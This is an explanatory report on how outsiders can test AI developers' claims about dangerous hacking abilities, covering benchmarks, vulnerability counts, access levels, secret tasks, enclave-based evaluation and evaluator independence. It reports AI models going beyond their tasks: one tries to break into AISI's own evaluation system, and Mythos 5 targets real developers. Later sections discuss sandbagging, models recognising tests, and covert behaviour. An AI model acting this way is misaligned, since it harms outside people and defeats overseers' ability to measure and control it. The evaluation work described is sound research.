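Chance cannot explain gaps like 21 to 0. Memorization is a more plausible explanation, since ExploitBench uses old flaws and GPT-6 Astra later did much worse on new ones. But the 12 cases in SCONE-bench became known after every tested model's training cutoff. In one ExploitBench task, Mythos also built a more reliable attack than any publicly known one. Seunghyun Lee, who helped create the benchmark, had once discussed the same approach privately with another expert and dismissed it as too complex.

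Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. The released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), with a score that models would otherwise have reached in about November 2026. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

The term "outside review" overstates how independent this evidence is. Of the four sets of tests that contributed most to Mythos's lead in the index, only AISI's simulations were run entirely without Anthropic. Anthropic ran Claude on ExploitBench and sent the transcripts to the benchmark's creators, who verified the results. It also ran the Claude models on ExploitGym and helped develop SCONE-bench. Still, ExploitBench's automatic grader is hard to fool, and AISI's results agree with the others.

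Anthropic's claim of a leap in exploiting flaws has therefore held up. The seven-month jump is large, but it gives Mythos only a short lead, and the same index is no evidence that Mythos could break into any well-defended system.

### More flaws, or more searching?

Because no comparable benchmark exists for finding flaws, Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 large organizations had published. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May, and Epoch expected both figures to grow as late records came in.

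The timing fits Anthropic's claim, but the number of flaws found depends on how hard people search as well as on how good their tools are, so the count alone can't show whether better tools caused the increase. Suppose an older model finds one serious flaw for every $1,000 of computing, so a company that spends $10,000 a month finds 10. If the company keeps that model and raises its monthly spending to $36,200, it finds about 36, which is 262% more. It would get the same increase by keeping its budget and switching to a model that finds 3.62 times as many flaws per dollar.

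In practice, returns usually diminish as spending grows, so spending would have to rise by more than that to explain the whole increase. But Anthropic had just handed out up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI was funding a similar effort called Daybreak. Many companies also assigned more engineers to the search and built better software around the models. Because spending rose just as the new model arrived, their effects are hard to separate.

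A fair test would give the old and new models the same code, harness and budget, and the people checking the findings wouldn't know which model produced them. The closest test so far is a private Anthropic benchmark in which a model has to find a flaw and at least crash the program with it. Mythos Preview did this 76.7% of the time, compared with 61.5% for Opus 4.8, a publicly sold model. The improvement is real but much smaller than the gap on ExploitBench, and outsiders can't check the results.

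Schneier goes further in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, where he says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. He fairly complains that Anthropic withholds the data others would need to judge, but without that data his own denial is unproven too. He also cites an analysis in which a smaller, cheaper model did as well with more help from its user. Epoch reports a claim by the startup AISLE that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. However, recognizing a flaw someone else has found is usually easier than finding it in millions of lines of code.

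### Firefox and curl

The strongest testimony for Mythos comes from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Its engineers fixed 22 security flaws in Firefox 148 after a search with Opus 4.6. Firefox 150, released in April, included fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos Preview identified. Schneier (2026), *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, quotes Mozilla describing the model it used as an "early version", so the number may understate what the released version could do.

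Mozilla found twelve times as many flaws in the second search, but it had also changed its methods, so the increase can't be credited to the model alone. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both better models and Mozilla's own much better techniques. After the first batch of flaws, Mozilla's engineers built a harness that writes and runs tests to confirm each suspected flaw, then ran many copies on different files. Even Opus 4.6 found an impressive number of unknown flaws this way. Mozilla also says that switching to a better model improved every stage of the process, but it doesn't give results for both models under the same conditions.

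Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 flaws as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. But it gives a high rating when a program fails in a dangerous way, without building an attack to test whether attackers could use the flaw. A single flaw of this kind usually isn't enough to take over Firefox, which has several layers of protection. Mozilla saw the model repeatedly try one route that an earlier redesign had closed. The model made finding flaws faster, but Mozilla said it had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found, according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

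Mythos did much less for curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, curl's lead developer, Stenberg (2026), writes that he expected a long list of security flaws, but Mythos's report contained five "confirmed" ones. His team accepted one, of low severity. Epoch describes the other four as false positives, but Stenberg counts three false positives and one ordinary bug. The report also listed about twenty non-security bugs, hardly any of which were false alarms.

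Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than earlier tools and called the hype "primarily marketing". However, curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. Other AI tools had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes over the previous eight to ten months, perhaps a dozen or more of them for security flaws, so a later tool would have fewer flaws left to find even if it were better. Stenberg acknowledged this and said the model might do better on other projects. He also couldn't try different instructions, because someone else ran the single scan for him.

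The order of the searches has the opposite effect in Firefox, where Opus 4.6 had the first chance at the easy flaws and Mythos still found far more. Together, the two cases suggest that earlier models could already find many flaws, that nobody had used them on most software as intensively as on curl, and that Mythos arrived just as large companies started to do so.

### What became of the thousands of findings

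In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that its partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Outsiders can't check most of these, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. Anthropic gave more detail about its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects:

- Mythos reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical.
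- People, mostly at six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of the 6,202.
- They judged 1,587 of those to be real (90.6%), and 1,094 to be both real and of high or critical severity (62.4%).

Anthropic projected from these figures that the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws, assuming that the findings people had examined were typical of the rest.

By September the total had grown to 26,153, but only 2,736 had reached Anthropic's public ledger of disclosures, and software maintainers had fixed 202. Garrity (2026) reports these figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, an analysis for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. Garrity noticed that Anthropic had withdrawn 245 findings, more than maintainers had fixed, and questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90% were real.

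The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because another 2,096 findings were still waiting for a fix and a withdrawal takes much less work than a repair. The 245 withdrawals are 9% of the ledger, about the share expected from Anthropic's figure. The true rate will depend on what maintainers decide about the rest. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws but its ledger listed only 202, which is a bigger problem for anyone checking the claim.

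Claude also rated flaws as more serious than maintainers did. Among findings with both ratings, Claude classed 91.5% as high or critical, while maintainers classed 51.3% that way. Some of this gap comes from selection. Claude rated only 27% of all the May findings high or critical, so the ledger overrepresents those it considered worst, and scores chosen for being high tend to fall when somebody else checks them. But the gap is large enough to make the headline counts hard to take literally. It also weakens Epoch AI's suggestion that Mythos's main advantages in this area are fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity, though Mythos could overrate flaws and still judge them better than older models do.

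The evidence for fewer false alarms is stronger. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, considered the model's false-alarm rate lower than that of human testers, and even Stenberg's report contained few false alarms outside its short list of supposed security flaws. Reducing false alarms can matter as much as finding more flaws, because people have to check every report. The partners got free access and aren't neutral, but Stenberg had no reason to flatter Anthropic. On the evidence so far, Mythos is very good at finding flaws, but nobody has shown that it is much better than earlier models given the same budget.

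### Better-defended networks

AISI has since built simulations that address some of the objections to The Last Ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls, and its designers didn't deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

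The model succeeded in all 12 attempts, which puts its true success rate between about 74% and 100%, a much more certain result than 3 successes in 10. But the result applies only to this network, which still had no security team watching it. A setup error also gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit the public version. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless told organizations to reassess their defenses now, as Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

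Safeguards offer no such protection when anyone can download a model and remove them. In May, Cheng and colleagues predicted that models on the level of Mythos would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found it about as good as Mythos 5, Anthropic's June model, on three new simulations with stronger security. On one of them, Kimi completed 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 completed 2, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Neither model completed Zero Energy. Mythos 5 was slightly better at hacking than Mythos Preview, so Kimi's release fulfilled the prediction at the early end of its range.

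### Have attackers used these abilities?

Real attacks changed less than April's warnings might have suggested. Garrity (2026), in *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, checked 1,061 flaws found with AI's help against records of attacks in the first half of the year. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, close to the rate for all published flaws. They had used one of the 126 published flaws that he traced to Glasswing. Attackers used about 200 newly published flaws within a month of publication, almost the same number as in 2024 and 2025.

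The median time between the publication of a flaw and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80. This looks more worrying, but attackers may not have become faster. The number of published flaws had grown by 45% in six months, so a larger share of all flaws were new, which alone could shorten the median.

Recorded Future (2026), a company that tracks cyberattacks, similarly found that most attackers who used AI in those months added it to familiar methods rather than running fully autonomous operations. Both companies sell security services, so they would have little to gain from playing down a threat.

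These records are weak evidence against Anthropic's claim about what the model can do. Garrity counted attacks on flaws that defenders had found and published, usually with a fix available. An attacker with a strong model could look for different flaws and keep them secret, or use AI to attack flaws that people had found, and neither kind of attack would appear among the 14. Anthropic had also kept Mythos Preview from the public throughout the spring, so few criminals could have used it. One would expect a quiet spring if the model was overrated, but also if it was dangerous and the restrictions worked.

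In the clearest reported case of Mythos acting against real people, Mythos 5 targeted real software developers during an AISI exercise while running without its safety filters, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Garrity's data end in June, about five months before anyone could download a model as good at hacking as Mythos 5.

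## How can an outsider test a dangerous-capability claim?

AISI could test Mythos quickly because Anthropic had given it the model and AISI had already built networks for models to attack. Most claims of danger have no ready-made test, so somebody has to design one. Each choice in the design limits what the result can show, starting with how the tester words the claim.

### Turning the claim into one that can fail

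Salaudeen and colleagues advise stating the claim in full. A tester should also reword it until a result could contradict it. "A leap in cyber skills" is too vague for any result to contradict, but a tester can check whether a model with $1,000 of computing and no human help takes over at least a quarter of the company networks it attacks, and whether it takes over a larger share than its predecessor.

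A testable claim about a dangerous capability specifies a task, a budget, a threshold and a comparison with the previous model. Testers use the threshold to judge whether the danger exists and the comparison to judge whether the new model adds to it. They need both, because a new model can be dangerous even if it is no worse than its predecessor.

The tester should write all this down before the first run, including which results would leave the question open. Someone who picks the threshold after seeing a 30% success rate can set it at 25% or 35% to get the conclusion they prefer.

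The wording should also make clear whether the claim is about the model or the product. Safeguards may stop a very capable model from helping a criminal, so testing what the model can do should be separate from testing what the public can do with it.

### What each level of access can confirm

| Access | What an outsider can confirm | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents only | Whether the developer's evidence, if accurate, supports its conclusion | Whether the developer ran the tests as described |
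| The public product | What customers, including criminals, can get from it now | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| Early access | Whether the model succeeds at the tester's own tasks before release | Whether the released version is the same, and what more time would reveal |
| Internal results and staff | Whether the developer ran its tests as described and left out bad results | Anything hidden outside the records the tester sees |
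| Open weights | Almost any ability, including after further training, and anyone can repeat the test | How the developer trained the model, and whether hosted copies match it |

The levels can overlap. For example, an outsider with early access might not see any internal results, and may or may not get a version of the model without safeguards.

A version without safeguards matters most for testing a claim about what a model can do. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the public product's filters can hide a model's abilities, and usage limits may keep testers from making enough attempts. They recommend letting testers switch the filters off and use a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Testing the public version as well shows how much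 protection the safeguards provide.

Charnock and colleagues also distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internals, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next token, and may let testers train the model on their own examples. White-box access gives them full use of the internals. Token probabilities are particularly useful for studying rare behavior. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 1,000 tries on average, a tester who can only read answers needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who has the token probabilities and knows which answer to look for can calculate its probability directly.

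Time is often the tightest limit on outside testing. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is considered appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and the evaluator Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have but can rarely design new ones or repair those that fail. Over a longer period, however, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version that outsiders tested may differ from the one it releases.

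Access to staff and internal results lets outsiders check the developer's own work. The simplest form is a written statement, such as OpenAI's assurance to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months testing one system, take most of the company's statements on trust and charge perhaps $300,000 to $600,000. At the next level, they work for months, at a cost of $1 million or more, and rerun a sample of the company's tests, which can expose cherry-picked results. Only the top two levels aim to detect deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January that neither was feasible yet.

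Open weights solve most of these problems, as long as the tester runs the right model. Many people use a copy hosted by another company, and that company can save money by substituting a smaller or compressed version. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the published weights. A tester who downloads the weights avoids this risk.

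### Tasks that the model cannot have seen

To rule out memorized answers, a tester can keep the tasks secret or write new ones after the model's training data ends. Secret tasks allow fair comparisons over several years, but outsiders can't inspect them for the kinds of faults that OpenAI found in coding benchmarks. A tester can publish new tasks after the test so that others can check them, but then needs another set for the next model, which may be harder or easier than the first.

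ARC Prize uses secret tasks in its verification program, ARC Prize Verified. It recognizes a score as verified only if the model earned it on hidden tasks through the foundation's own process, because developers' own figures often rest on different tasks and prompts. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* divides the tasks into three sets:

- Anyone can download the public tasks and practice on them.
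- The foundation uses the "semi-private" tasks to test commercial models for its leaderboard.
- Only a few trusted parties can see the private tasks, which decide the foundation's competition.

The middle set is only semi-private because testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its developer's computers. The foundation requires developers to agree not to keep the data, but it acknowledges that some tasks may leak over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also doesn't give models web search, since a search query could expose part of a task online.

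The foundation looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private tasks. In ARC-AGI-1, its oldest benchmark, the public tasks are easier, so models should do better on them, and a shrinking gap suggests that the semi-private tasks have leaked. In ARC-AGI-3, the semi-private games are supposed to be easier, so a leak would widen the gap. The foundation accepts a difference of up to 15 points on ARC-AGI-3 when it verifies outside submissions, and a moderate leak could fit within that. The expected difference can also fail to appear. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, although OpenAI ran the public games and the foundation ran the others. The comparison also stops working once models score near 100% on both sets.

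Test tasks can leak into training data by accident. A developer may store requests to investigate faults or abuse, and an employee may later add the stored text to the training data without knowing that it contains a test. A tester can limit the damage by holding back half of the tasks until the next model arrives. If that model does much better on the half its developer has already received than on an equally hard half that no developer has seen, the first half has probably leaked.

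### Proving which model produced a score

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require developers to hand over their weights or testers to hand over their questions, which both are reluctant to do. The test uses a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that encrypts everything in its memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it.

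The manufacturer builds a secret number into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone verify the chip's signature. When the enclave starts, the chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs it, a step called attestation. The developer and the tester each check that the hash matches the software they agreed on. The developer then sends in the encrypted weights, and the tester sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results both sides approved, and shuts down. To cheat, the company that runs the computer would normally have to collude with the manufacturer.

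*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced in August 2026 that Google DeepMind had tried double-blind evaluation on a small commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The auditing institute AVERI tested how the model responded to dangerous requests, using prompts that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, an earlier trial in 2024 used only public material, including GPT-2, so neither side had a real secret to protect.

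The Gemini pilot protected real secrets but still required considerable trust in Google. The company owned the model, ran the cloud service, and signed and verified the attestation. AVERI also accepted some proprietary Google code that it could not fully inspect. The test used a single graphics chip, whereas the largest models need many. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on contracts and code review, since encryption adds less than 5% to the computation. NIST is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations and expects them to inform voluntary standards.

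An enclave can also produce a public record of the result. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) used an enclave to sign a statement linking a score to the hashes of the model, the questions and the grading code. A customer could later check that a service was running the model with that hash. Their prototype ran a small Llama model, compressed to fit, and was slow because it used ordinary processors. It produced fewer than two tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. They expect suitable graphics chips to reduce the extra cost to about five times the normal price.

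Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust a chip manufacturer. The developer publishes a code that commits it to one set of weights, then proves mathematically that those weights produced a result, without revealing them. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports taking 131 seconds to prove the main calculations of a model with 13 billion parameters, and less than half a second to check the proof. If each proof covers 512 tokens, an attempt at AISI's simulated network attack that used the full limit of 100 million tokens would need about 195,000 proofs. Producing them would take a single machine around 300 days, for a model far smaller than the leading ones. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) presents a method intended for a model with 671 billion parameters, but the length of agentic tests remains a problem.

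A much simpler check is already practical for open-weight models. *DiFR* (2025) describes how a tester can regenerate a hosted model's answers on a trusted copy, using the same random choices, and compare the two token by token. Within 300 tokens, this comparison almost perfectly distinguishes the original model from a heavily compressed version.

None of these methods can show that a test was good, because a proof of a score is just as valid when the score came from a poor test harness.

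### Tools, budgets and fair comparisons

The harness should be at least as good as one a serious attacker would build. Testers can develop it on practice tasks that don't count toward the result, to avoid tailoring it to the real ones. They should then raise the computing budget until the success rate stops improving. If the model is still improving at the largest budget tested, as Mythos was, they should report that, because the score then depends partly on their budget.

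The hardest choice is whether to give the model internet access. Real attackers can look things up and download tools, so a model without a connection may do worse in a test than it would when helping them. But a connected model can also reach people outside the test. AISI had given its agents internet access to make its tests more realistic before some of them acted against real people this summer. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring tests as they run and changed how it designs them. By October it could resume most of its evaluation work. A tester without AISI's resources could give the model an offline copy of public documentation and tools, and report that the result may be too low.

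Testers need to prepare the previous model as carefully as the new one. If they spend a month on a harness for the new model and then use it unchanged for the old one, they will exaggerate the improvement. Spending equal time preparing each model, on the same practice tasks, largely prevents this.

When a test compares a model with skilled people on "the same budget", that can mean the same time or the same money. A model may use $50 of computing in the time a specialist earns $1,000. Equal money is usually the better basis for testing a claim of danger, since an attacker could spend the specialist's $1,000 on 20 attempts by the model. Equal time matters more to defenders, who need to know how quickly they must react.

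### Reading the transcripts

A model may pass a test without using the ability the test is meant to measure, as when coding models looked up the existing fix. It may also fail because it refused, had too small a budget or was given a broken task, rather than because it lacks the ability.

AISI found an extreme example in a hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation system, which set off a security alert. In a table of scores, this would have looked like an ordinary failure, but the transcript showed that the task was broken and that the model would go well outside it to get a result. AISI also uses an automated monitor to look for cheating, but treats the monitor's count as a minimum because it misses some cases.

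Testers who can't read every attempt should read all the successes and a random sample of the failures, ideally without knowing which model produced them. If they find a faulty task, they should remove it for every model and person in the comparison, because removing only the suspicious successes would bias the result.

Transcripts show only what happened in the test, so testers should also look for evidence from real use. Useful sources include security firms that have used the model with a network owner's permission and companies that have investigated real attacks. To interpret a count of successes, testers also need to know the number of attempts. A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence against the claim if few criminals have had access to the model, as with Mythos Preview.

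### What 20 failures leave possible

Suppose a model fails all 20 attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures is (1 − p)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139, so the testers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 14%. A two-sided 95% interval, which allows for error in both directions, would extend to 17%. With more attempts, 3 divided by the number of attempts gives nearly the same upper limit as the one-sided calculation.

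| Attempts, all failures | Highest true rate still plausible | Chance of at least one success in ten tries at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 40% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 299 | 1% | 10% |

As the last column shows, 20 failures are compatible with a model that would probably succeed for anyone who ran it ten times.

These figures also assume that the attempts are independent and the tasks are typical. A model that fails 20 times on one network might easily break into the next one. Four attempts on each of five networks would be more informative, and one attempt on each of 20 would be better still.

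When hundreds of full attempts would cost too much, testers can measure each stage of an attack separately by starting the model with the earlier stages already complete. Suppose the model completes four stages in 50%, 40%, 60% and 30% of attempts. If the stages are independent, it would complete the whole attack about 3.6% of the time (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3). At that rate, twenty full attempts would all fail almost half the time. The method is less reliable if the model's mistakes in one stage cause problems in the next, because starting each stage from a clean state hides those problems.

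### Why ability may exceed the score

Even 299 failures set a limit only for that model with that harness, those instructions and that budget. Someone else may later get better results from the same weights, as OpenAI did with Sol on ARC-AGI-3. Once testers have ruled out luck, leaks and cheating, a score is a lower bound on what the model can do. It can be far below the model's real ability because of weak elicitation, sandbagging or the model's awareness of being tested.

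Sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly, is hard to detect. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of which sandbagged under certain conditions. Another team studied the models' answers and internal workings and tried retraining them, but couldn't reliably tell which were sandbagging. Further training reliably restored the hidden ability, even with one correct example of the task, but better prompts did not.

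This training sometimes improved the honest models too, so a jump in the score doesn't prove that a model was holding back. Testers who only want to know how dangerous the model is can still use the result, because the higher score is closer to the truth either way. Developers therefore have a strong reason to let outside testers train the model, which the public product may not allow.

CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a law firm's summary of a December 2025 AISI report, says that models could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when prompted to, but that AISI had no evidence of them attempting it spontaneously. That finding is a year old, and it offers limited reassurance because sandbagging is difficult to detect.

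Models are good at recognizing tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to judge whether records of AI sessions came from tests or from real use. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Among each of the three companies' models, the newest did best, so today's models are probably better still. But the researchers asked the question directly, and a model that can answer it may not consider it while working. Testers also can't measure how often a model notices a test by counting how often it mentions one, because it may notice without writing it down.

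It is less clear whether models behave differently when they recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) summarizes conflicting results. In one study, models that wrote about being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. In another, such remarks made Kimi K2.5 refuse more requests on a safety test. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo in which suppressing a model's reasoning about its situation led to more covert behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the test.

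Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, such as whether they refuse or deceive, rather than how well they can do a task. Awareness of being tested therefore undermines claims that a model is well behaved more than claims that it can hack. It can still spoil a hacking test if the model responds by sandbagging or looking for a shortcut. If the new model succeeds despite sandbagging, the result is stronger evidence of danger, because its real ability must be higher, but all of these problems make a failure weaker evidence of safety.

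### An invented claim, tested from start to finish

Suppose a developer announces that its new model, B, "breaks into company networks like an expert", and that safeguards prevent the public version from doing so. A group of outside testers restates this as three claims:

- Without safeguards and with $1,000 of computing, B takes over at least 25% of unfamiliar company networks.
- B does so at least twice as often as its predecessor, A, and about as often as human specialists.
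- The public version of B does so less than 1% of the time.

The developer gives the testers four weeks with both models, including versions without safeguards. The developer states in writing that the released B will have the same weights as the tested one, but the testers can't verify this. They build ten new networks, with ordinary security software but no human defenders, and spend a week preparing a harness for each model on separate practice networks. Each model then makes four attempts on each new network. Two specialists also attack each network, with ten hours apiece at $100 an hour, so they have the same budget as the models.

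At first B succeeds in 22 of 40 attempts, A in 8 of 40 and the specialists in 12 of 20. The testers then see from the transcripts that they left an administrator's password in a setup file on one network. B found it in all four attempts, A found it once, and so did one specialist. The testers remove that network from everyone's results. They then make 20 attempts with the public version of B on the other nine networks, using several known ways of bypassing its safeguards.

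| | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| B without safeguards | 18 of 36 | 50% | 33–67% |
| A without safeguards | 7 of 36 | 19% | 8–36% |
| Specialists | 11 of 18 | 61% | 36–83% |
| B, public version | 0 of 20 | 0% | Up to 14% (one-sided) |

The interval for B is too narrow because four attempts on the same network tend to have similar results. If the 36 attempts provide only as much information as about 19 independent ones, the interval widens to roughly 27–73%, with its lower end just above the 25% threshold. B succeeded 2.6 times as often as A, but even if every attempt were independent, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 5.4.

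In 15 of the 36 transcripts, B wrote that it was probably being tested. It succeeded in 8 of those 15 and in 10 of the other 21, so there is no sign that it held back when it identified a likely test. In three failures it was still making progress when the money ran out, which suggests that a larger budget would raise its score.

The testers ask security firms that have tried B on real networks with the owners' permission. The firms report five attempts against networks with defenders at work, and one succeeded. This shows that B can beat a defended network, but its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to 72%.

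The testers conclude that B without safeguards can take over undefended company networks often enough to meet the threshold, and that it is better than A. They haven't established that it is twice as good. They also can't tell whether it matches the specialists, because an 11-point difference could easily be chance with so few attempts. They don't know how often it would succeed against a defended network.

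The outside testers reject the developer's claim that its safeguards prevent misuse, because 20 failed attempts are too few to support it. Showing with 95% confidence that such attempts succeed at most 1% of the time would take 299 failures in a row, and even those would cover only the methods the testers thought of. The developer can truthfully say that outsiders tried 20 times to misuse the public version and failed.

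## Who does the checking, and how independent are they?

Before a release, the developer usually decides whether outsiders can test the model, how long they get and which results they may publish. Even an honest, skilled tester may not be independent if it relies on the developer for money, access, permission to publish or an invitation to test the next model.

### The testers and their terms

The contracts are rarely public and differ from test to test, but this is the usual pattern:

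| Tester | Who pays | Access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's own staff | The developer | Everything | The developer |
| Contracted specialists | The developer | Whatever the contract allows | Depends on the contract; results often appear in the developer's system card |
| METR | Donors | Unreleased models and some internal material, by invitation | METR, within confidentiality agreements |
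| AISI | The British government | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | AISI, which keeps some results private |
| CAISSI, the US testing center (earlier CAISI) | The US government | Unreleased models, by voluntary agreement | The US government |
| Epoch AI | Donors and clients, including developers | Mostly public products | Epoch, unless a client's contract limits it |
| Artificial Analysis | Subscribers and clients, including AI companies | Mostly public products | Artificial Analysis |

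Unlike outsiders, a developer's own staff can spend months testing versions of a model without safeguards and ask the people who trained it what went wrong. But a bad result may delay a launch that their colleagues have worked on for a year, and their employer decides what to publish.

Contracted specialists know things the developer's staff may not, such as how to grow a virus or break into a power company. OpenAI said in November 2025 that its payments to outside assessors never depend on the results. That removes the most direct conflict of interest, but a firm that wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate their securities, and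 a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another.

A developer that shops around for auditors can mislead the public even if every auditor is honest. Suppose each auditor has a 10% chance of mistakenly clearing a dangerous model. If the developer privately hires five auditors and their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one clears the model (1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41), and the developer could publish only that report. Nobody has shown that an AI developer has done this, but outsiders would struggle to notice if the contracts let the developer withhold the other reports.

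METR accepts free use of developers' models but takes no fees from them for its evaluations. Even so, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's 2025 report on GPT-5 because the company had shared sensitive information. METR disclosed this in the report and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

METR has also published conclusions unfavorable to a developer. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) published two reviews of that argument, one of the report as it first received it and one that anticipated Anthropic's changes, and recommended the original review to readers. Even the updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), finds that the report does not adequately support its conclusion.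 For a separate report on sabotage, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted text. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the redactions as well as the argument, so readers who can't see the missing passages at least have an outsider's opinion of them.

METR's criticism didn't stop Anthropic from giving it access to Mythos 5.1 later in the year. AISI, which doesn't depend on developers for money, did not test that model.

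Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis rely less on developers for access, because they mostly test products that anyone can buy. Artificial Analysis says it also uses accounts that don't identify it, which makes it harder for a company to give testers a better model than its customers get. But both have AI companies as clients, and one such arrangement damaged Epoch's reputation.

### Who paid for FrontierMath?

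In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished problems that professional mathematicians wrote for it. The best models solved under 2% of them. On December 20, OpenAI said its o3 model had scored about 25%. That day, Epoch added a note to its paper acknowledging OpenAI's support, but few people noticed until January 2025, when critics pointed out that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

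Epoch replied that its contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. It admitted it should have pushed harder for the right to tell the mathematicians, some of whom hadn't known who was paying. It also said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch measured a score of only about 10%. Comparing this with OpenAI's earlier score proves little, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, which had also used more computing power and been tested on an earlier set of problems.

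Epoch's main protection was to hold back the solutions to about 50 of the roughly 300 problems, so that it could compare a model's scores on the two sets. This check is weak because chance alone could produce a gap of up to 13 points for a model that scores about 25%. A funder can also benefit without training on the problems, for example by using them to choose the best harness, while its rivals can't see them.

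### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. A letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, set out conditions for such arrangements, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

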